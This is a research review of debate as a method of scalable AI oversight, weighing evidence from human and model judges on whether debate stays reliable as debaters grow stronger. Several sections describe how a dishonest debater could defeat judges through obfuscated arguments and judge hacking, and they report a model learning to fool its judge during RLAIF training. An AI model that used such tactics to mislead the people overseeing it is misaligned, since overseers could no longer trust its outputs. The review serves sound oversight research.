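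The loss is smaller when estimating accuracy for a single format, because each judge saw only about 11 sessions in each of the four formats. It can be smaller still when comparing formats. Every judge worked in all four, so a judge who was good overall raised accuracy in both debate and consultancy, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference between them. Judges who are unusually good at only one format still add noise.

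The same formula applies to questions. The trial had 47 questions, with about 20 judgements on each. Each judgement used a new transcript, so one bad debate could not mislead several people, but judgements on the same question were still all affected by how hard it was.

Michael and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing the variance of verdicts across the whole experiment with the average variance within a story. If some stories were easy and others hard, the variance within stories would be lower. For human debate, the variance was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall. Only human consultancy had a lower variance within stories (0.19) than overall (0.20). With fewer than three human debates per story, this check could miss a modest effect, but the experiment would also lose little information from such an effect.

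### How much judges differ

Parrish and colleagues compared the same workers' accuracy across conditions. Workers' accuracy with the story alone correlated at 0.30 with their accuracy when snippets were added, and at 0.43 with their accuracy when arguments were added too. The correlation between the two conditions with snippets was only 0.15. They concluded that some workers were better at the task in general, perhaps because they chose better words to search for.

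These correlations understate how stable skill is, because each worker's measured accuracy includes luck. Workers averaged about 23 judgements per condition. If skill was the same in every condition, the correlations imply that ρ was between 0.01 and 0.03. The two most similar conditions have the lowest correlation, which is odd, but with fewer than 200 workers, the margins of error are above 0.1.

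In the 2023 experiment, two judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. If they judged 18 each and had only the average 84% chance of being right in each debate, each would have had about a 5% chance of a perfect record. Several other people were also judging, so luck alone could have produced two perfect records, though skill probably helped.

The top half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of their human debates, but a group of equally skilled judges could easily produce the same result. A judge with an 84% chance of being right in each debate would get at least nine out of ten right about half the time.

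Michael and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to separate differences between judges from differences between formats. The model gives each format an average accuracy and lets each judge be better or worse than average, both overall and in each format. It measures accuracy in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. For a typical judge, the log-odds were 1.8 in human debate and 0.7 lower in human consultancy, or accuracies of about 86% and 75%. The difference remained only just significant (p = 0.0487).

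This result makes it less likely that debate did better only because better judges happened to see more debates. But the model doesn't account for differences between debaters or stories.

The table converts the model's estimates into the accuracy of a fairly weak judge (one standard deviation below the typical judge) and a fairly strong one (one standard deviation above).

| Format | Weaker judge | Typical judge | Stronger judge |
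|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 52% | 86% | 97% |

The spread in human debate corresponds to a ρ of about 0.02, similar to that of the 2022 workers. In human consultancy, ρ is closer to 0.09. Khan and colleagues' judges also differed more in consultancy. The range for GPT-4 consultancy is very rough because it comes from only 76 sessions, but it fits participants' reports that they learned tricks to make GPT-4 give itself away. Consultancy results therefore depend more on who the judges were than debate results do, which also makes debate's lead over consultancy uncertain.

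None of the main experiments measured how consistent a single judge is, because nobody judged the same transcript twice. Judges seem to choose an answer by accident only rarely. Khan and colleagues concluded from the judges' written explanations that in about five of the 953 verdicts, the judge had meant to choose the other answer. The order of the options made little difference to people who had read a debate, but more to those who saw only the question. To measure the remaining inconsistency, researchers could show judges some of their old transcripts several months later, though judges might remember them.

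### Practice, pay and starting beliefs

Practice can add random variation to an experiment's results or favor one condition over another. The 2022 workers improved by about four points as they went along, but they alternated between conditions in a balanced random order, so no condition gained an advantage. The 2023 judges had more practice with debate than with consultancy, which may have favored debate. A four-point improvement would be a large part of the ten-point difference between the two conditions, although nobody knows whether those judges improved at the same rate.

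Nobody has measured fatigue directly. The 2022 workers became slightly more accurate over dozens of short tasks, so they don't seem to have tired. Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. A consultancy of eleven rounds could still be more tiring than a 90-second task.

Pay also varied within a single study. Carro and colleagues paid their consultancy judges an average of £11.48 an hour and the judges in the main debate condition £16.93, partly because the researchers revised their estimates of how long the tasks would take. The debate group that went on to talk with AI models earned the least, £10.40, and also gained the least from the debate. With only three debate groups, this could easily be coincidence, but paying every group the same rate would have ruled out pay as an explanation.

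When judges decide when to stop, some stop too early, and they base their verdicts on different amounts of evidence. Human debates in 2023 lasted 2.7 rounds on average with a standard deviation of 1.1, and GPT-4 consultancies lasted 4.2 rounds with a standard deviation of 3.8. A fixed number of rounds removes this variation, but it prevents a confused judge from asking for another round.

Differences in judges' starting beliefs add noise. The three groups of debate judges in the science experiment started at 41%, 52% and 50%. Comparing each judge's answers before and after the debate removes much of this variation. By a rough calculation, the paired answers of the 92 judges in the main condition measured the change as precisely as two separate groups of 200 people would have. This helps little in story experiments, where nearly everyone starts out guessing.

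Filtering out weak or careless people narrows the spread between judges. In the first 2022 experiment, 400 people took a reading test, 249 scored above the 90% threshold, and 194 went on to judge. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of 30 recruits. Results from filtered judges apply only to people who would pass the same filter, but that may be acceptable, since an AI developer would also choose and train its judges.

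### Model judges can repeat the same mistakes

A model judge is cheap enough to run thousands of times, which reduces the error from having few judgements. Elasky and colleagues point out that human labels are expensive, but machine labels can be brittle or exploitable. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 model decisions alongside the answers of their 507 human participants.

Repeating judgements doesn't reduce a bias that affects them all in the same way. Khan and colleagues tried using GPT-4-Base to estimate how sure a judge was of each answer, and found that it always predicted option A. If A is correct half the time, a judge that always picks A will be 50% accurate regardless of the arguments, and enough repetitions will leave almost no uncertainty in that figure.

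Other model judges had milder biases. They favored longer arguments, gave weight to unverified quotations despite instructions not to, and sometimes changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo could be more than 98% confident both before and after such a reversal. It was also overconfident on the same transcripts where people had been too cautious. The researchers limited the length of arguments and had models judge every debate with the answers in both orders, but these measures correct only biases that someone has noticed.

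Majority voting helps distinguish random errors from shared ones because it corrects most of the random ones. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each debate three times and the researchers took the majority verdict, its accuracy rose from about 79% to about 83%, and more votes didn't raise it further. If its errors had been independent, three votes would have raised its accuracy to about 89%, so the model must have repeated most of its errors each time.

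Human judges' votes were much closer to independent than the model's. In Khan and colleagues' trial, each question received about five human judgements per format. If five judges are each right 88% of the time and vote independently, their majority will be right almost 99% of the time. The actual figure for debate, with votes weighted by confidence, was 95% to 98%. The comparison with the model favours people, because each person read a different transcript while the model reread the same one.

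Human judges can be more accurate than a model and still give noisier results. In debates, human judges were 88% accurate and GPT-4-Turbo was 76% accurate. The human figure for static debate comes from about 240 judgements, so its margin of error is about four points before allowing for clustering. Calculated the same way, 76% accuracy over 23,000 judgements, the size of the model tournament, would have a margin of about half a point. But the tournament used only 291 questions, with about 80 debates on each, so that margin is too narrow for estimating the model's accuracy on new questions.

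### Whether model judges agree more across studies

Experiments with model judges agree no better than those with people, which suggests that noise isn't the main reason for the mixed results. Debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points when GPT-4-Turbo judged stories, but between 2 and 3 points when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the science debates. Among models with no assigned belief, the change from before to after a science debate ranged from a gain of 6 points for GPT-5.2 to a loss of 25 for Gemma-3-4B, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

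The same model can look like a good judge in one study and a bad one in another. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B did 19 points better with debate than with consultancy on COVID-19 claims. In the science experiment, researchers gave open models a starting belief, and Qwen2.5-7B was the only one whose accuracy fell significantly after debates. The baselines and instructions differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but knowing one wouldn't have let you predict the other.

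By comparison, the results from people are surprisingly uniform. In the table of sample sizes above, the five comparisons of debate with consultancy show differences of +10, −2, +10, +10 and +9 points. Weighted by precision, they average about nine points, and they vary no more than chance would produce (p ≈ 0.5, treating judgements as independent). Even the GPT-4 result from 2023 is consistent with the others, because its margin of error is so wide. The calculation leaves out the code pilots, which the researchers who ran them considered invalid, and the smaller lead on climate claims.

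With margins this wide, the human studies could also miss real differences of several points. The disagreements among model judges are harder to attribute to chance, and running the same model more often would not resolve them. Researchers would learn more about whether debate helps model judges in general by testing ten models than by collecting ten times as many verdicts from one.

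## What the human evidence says about stronger debaters

Developers want to use debate to supervise systems stronger than today's, so a good result with one set of debaters is useful only if the scaling claim is true.

### A test of the claim

The scaling claim is that a fixed group of judges will get at least as large a share of questions right when two equally matched debaters both become more capable. Extra capability helps the honest debater expose lies, but it also helps the dishonest one tell them, so the judges stay as accurate only if the honest debater gains at least as much.

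Judges' accuracy could stay the same on a fixed set of questions and still fall in practice, because developers will give stronger systems harder work. People who are right 85% of the time about short stories may do much worse with a new proof. It still makes sense to start with fixed questions, because then only the debaters change.

In such an experiment, the same people would judge debates by a weak, a middling and a strong model, each arguing against a copy of itself. All three models would debate the same questions. Judges would remember a question they had already seen, so each judge would see it only once, and the researchers would rotate the questions so that each came up equally often with every model. They would also have to rank the models by something other than how often they persuade these judges, or "capability" would just mean persuasiveness.

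Each model would need a consultancy condition too, to check that it can mislead people when nobody contradicts it.

If judges' accuracy fell from 85% with the weakest model to 80% with the strongest, an experiment would need about 900 independent judgements per model, or 2,700 for three models, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. No human trial so far has had this design.

### What the human trials compare

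In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges did about 6 points better with human debaters than with GPT-4. The 95% range for this gap runs from about 4 points in GPT-4's favour to 17 points in the humans' favour. GPT-4 also differed from the human debaters in more than skill. For example, it had been trained towards honesty, had no teammates to discuss tactics with, and debated in later sessions.

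In consultancy, accuracy instead fell by about 6 points when people replaced GPT-4, which the researchers found encouraging. But the 12-point difference between the changes in debate and consultancy has a 95% range from −4 to 29, so it could be due to chance.

The 2024 trial doesn't settle the matter either. Khan and colleagues used different questions for the weaker models, and they measured the steady rise across 20 debaters only with model judges.

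A rise or fall in accuracy across trials from different years can't show whether debate works better with stronger debaters, because the trials also differed in their subject matter and judges. Accuracy after debate was 88% with GPT-4-Turbo, 70% with GPT-4o and 58% in the main condition with Claude Opus 4.5. But the first trial used hidden stories, the second COVID-19 claims and the third unfamiliar science, and each had different judges, some of whom started out with false beliefs.

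### The best case for the claim

Supporters can cite the persuasiveness tournament, in which the honest side's advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* adds evidence from training debaters. The researchers repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer the speeches that persuaded a judge. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on the human verdicts from the 2023 and 2024 story experiments, which makes it one of the closest substitutes for a human judge tried so far.

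Training the debaters raised this judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), although the training signal never included the correct answers. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such gain.

The researchers also tried "double consultancy", in which the judge reads arguments for both answers from advisers who never see each other's speeches. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so hearing both sides accounted for much of debate's benefit, even without rebuttals. But accuracy in double consultancy did not rise with the advisers' skill. Rebuttals may therefore matter little at first and more as debaters improve, which would help explain why the short exchanges of 2022 did not help judges.

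In the human trials, judges were about ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether the debaters were humans, GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-4o. That lead matters to a developer who has to choose a method of supervision. It isn't direct evidence for the scaling claim, because each trial measured it at only one level of capability. If stronger models lowered accuracy from 85% to 70% in debate and from 75% to 55% in consultancy, debate's lead would grow from 10 points to 15 even though the scaling claim would be false.

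### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The most serious objection came from experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how they changed the rules each time dishonest debaters found a new trick. When debaters dodged questions, the researchers made both sides state explicit claims, chose one disputed claim to pursue in the next round, and let the last round decide the winner. When debaters used ambiguous words and later picked whichever meaning suited them, the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater who did not know which way the debate had gone.

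No rule stopped obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long chain of reasoning that contains a fatal error, but neither debater knows where the error is. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can say only that some step must be wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know it is a product of smaller primes, but nobody has found them. The honest debater says it has smaller prime factors and cites a test that can show this without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but if the honest debater could always tell which one, they could factor the number.

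The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument by claiming that the proof behind the test has a mistake somewhere. Each debater then tells the judge that the other's reasoning contains an error but can't locate it. Barnes and Christiano don't think this would work in this case, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is far easier than factoring the number. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart.

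Their method for building one starts with an answer that may be false. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim also has to sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues for it, then repeats the process. With luck, the debater soon reaches a claim that is true and easy to defend. Otherwise, the debater collects false claims that the opponent has let pass and can use them to support almost anything.

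If the finished argument has 100 steps and one is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, the judge would have to check 90 steps, so debate would save little work.

The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano started writing out two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 steps before it was half finished. At the end points, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a statement was certain or 96% likely. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. The most confident judges in 2023 were overconfident, which supports the researchers' view.

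This objection threatens the scaling claim because more capable debaters can write longer and more technical arguments. The honest debater improves too, but ordinary improvement may never be enough to find the flaw, as with factoring a very large number.

The evidence is still limited. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they studied, but they give no figures for how often judges fell for them. They were also less sure that the tactic helps in free-form debates, where a liar has simpler options. But the later successes with human judges aren't evidence against the objection, because a question about a short story usually depends on a few quotations, and speeches of 100 or 150 words leave little room to hide an error.

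### Ruling out fragile arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which an honest debater can win without doing vastly more computation than the opponent. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The guarantee covers only stable arguments, where small errors in the parts do not overturn the whole. It also holds only on average over many questions.

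*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler set of rules for the same kind of argument. Alice breaks her claim into parts. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one part to dispute further.

In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption that everyone agrees to accept if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. She says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption is actually unsupported, at most half of the papers really back it, so at least one sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misdescribed. Bob picks a paper at random from those she cites, and his chance of catching a false claim is at least

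(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

With eight such picks, Bob has about a 90% chance of catching at least one. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one false claim could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules he doesn't have to, because he can point out that her argument depends on a single paper.

Each part may need breaking up too. If Bob has a 1/4 chance of choosing a false part at each level, his chance of doing so three levels in a row is 1/64, and he needs about 147 attempts for a 90% chance of success. That is still far less work than checking everything when each claim has 99 parts. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers each individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do fundamentally better without assuming more about human judgement.

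The drawback is that an honest debater may not use a fragile argument, even a correct one. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, since people should distrust an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgements all being right. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification short enough or robust enough to check in this way. If they are right, the new rules protect judges from bad arguments partly by preventing debaters from defending some true answers.

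These proofs also treat the human answer to each small question as correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption for a person questioning a single model. In its protocol, the person accepts a claim only after enough small checks pass, and rejects it as soon as one fails. Extra checks make the person less likely to accept a false claim, but more likely to reject a true one by mistake.

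If a person wrongly rejects a true claim in 2% of checks, 85% of honest arguments survive eight checks, but only about 5% survive 147. Applying Li and colleagues' rules to people will therefore require some way to recheck apparent errors. Zhang and colleagues tested their own idea only with models as the verifier, so nobody yet knows how reliable people would be in that role.

### Learning to exploit the judge's mistakes

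A dishonest debater can win with a short argument if it is one the judge gets wrong. Suppose a debate depends on whether a positive test means a patient is almost certainly ill. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test finds every case but also flags 1% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 11 test positive and only one of them is ill. Many people would still accept the dishonest debater's claim, because a test that is "99% accurate" sounds decisive.

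The honest debater can explain the arithmetic, and that may be enough in this case. The danger is that people keep making some mistakes even after an explanation, and a debater can choose which claims to argue about. If judges get only 5% of simple claims wrong, a debater who can steer the debate towards any of 20 unrelated claims has a 64% chance of having at least one that judges will get wrong.

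Researchers call this judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) gives a theoretical argument showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. The human trials show milder signs of the problem, such as the failed debates of 2023 in which the dishonest side played to a judge's false intuition. But none of the debaters in those trials had been trained against human judges, which is how a model would find such weaknesses systematically.

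Training against model judges suggests what could happen with human ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model wrote a solution and the judge rewarded it if the solution looked right. The rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions eventually fell, because the model was learning to fool the judge.

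In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned rewards for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones stayed about the same for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary RLAIF and 77.3% for training with the correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between those two methods, and the model didn't later lose the accuracy it had gained. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, adding another round of debate compensated.

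This is some of the best evidence for the scaling claim from any kind of judge, because the debaters improved during training while the judge stayed the same. The result depended on a word limit, though. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but stopped critics from explaining some points properly. The researchers think debate training will probably end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

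Longer arguments can sway people too, as the first 2022 experiment found. A word limit stops debaters from exploiting this weakness, but developers can write such rules only for weaknesses they already know about.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest juries of varied judges, whose errors should overlap less. Carro and colleagues tried this with panels of seven model judges that discussed each debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges with the right answer gave it up 17% of the time when the majority was wrong, while judges with the wrong answer corrected it 9% of the time when the majority was right. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11% and 28%. Variety helped model judges, but researchers have not yet tested a varied human jury against a debater trained to win.

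UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argues that debate could train safe systems, but its argument requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and a guarantee that training explores enough strategies.

### Whether model judges can stand in for people

Most studies of stronger debaters use weaker models as judges because human trials are slow and expensive. Kenton and colleagues ran the largest early study in 2024, with nine tasks and about five million calls to models. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the judge could not see a source text. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies. Kenton and colleagues suspected that models have had little practice at judging debates, since their training favours answering questions directly. They called for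 comparisons with human judges.

Later results give less support to the idea that debate simply works better as debaters get stronger. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how often weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate, a hidden-identity party game and a search for planted flaws in code. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but even in debate, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

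Elasky and colleagues' own experiments suggest why. A model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic, free to agree or disagree, commented on it for a weaker judge. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Under the main instructions, the gains were 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings where debate made no difference, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge tended to summarise its comments without checking them.

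As debaters improve and the judge stays the same, the critic's advantage should grow, but its objections may also become too hard for the judge to check. Debate might therefore work best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is moderate. Carro and colleagues see signs of this in their own results and in those of Kenton and colleagues, but call the idea tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. Their human judges, who presumably faced the largest gap, benefited from debate, while several model judges did not.

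Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that models should collaborate instead of competing when the judge is weak. In their experiments, two models could change their positions while looking for the exact point on which they disagreed. On expert-level questions, model judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions, compared with 49.2% after standard debates. However, the method assumes that both models reason honestly, so it offers little protection from the deceptive systems that debate is meant to guard against.

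People and models judge debates differently, which matters for all of these results. With hidden stories, human judges were more accurate than model judges in every format that Khan and colleagues tried. On the science questions, people who held a false belief about the topic went from 20% right before a debate to 44% after it. Among models instructed to hold the same kind of belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. Being instructed to hold a belief isn't the same as believing something, though, and these models were also instructed to change their view if the debate gave them strong reasons. The two instructions may have been hard for some models to reconcile.

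Fine-tuning model judges on human verdicts may narrow the difference between them and human judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates* fine-tuned its GPT-4-Turbo judge this way. Before fine-tuning, the judge agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. Afterwards it was more accurate and better calibrated. But a judge trained on verdicts on weak debaters may not predict how people respond to tactics those debaters never used.

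Model judges are therefore useful for finding problems, such as the critic that won by writing more, and for choosing which designs to test with people. Rising accuracy among model judges is weaker evidence about how people would do, because the two groups can respond to the same debates in opposite ways.

### Scaling statements that the human data permit

People probably judge questions about stories hidden from them more accurately when the debaters are competent rather than clumsy. Both the 2023 comparison and the trial with weaker models suggest this, although neither varied only the debaters' skill.

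In experiments with human judges, debate's lead over consultancy has not obviously disappeared as models have improved. But the tasks changed, and the latest figure, from debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, is very uncertain, so we can't tell whether the lead would have grown or shrunk on the same questions.

The data do not establish the scaling claim. They are consistent with human accuracy rising as debaters become more capable, levelling off, or falling once arguments become too hard to check. They also do not cover debaters trained to win against people, or arguments long enough to hide an error from both sides, which are the cases where the critics expect debate to fail.
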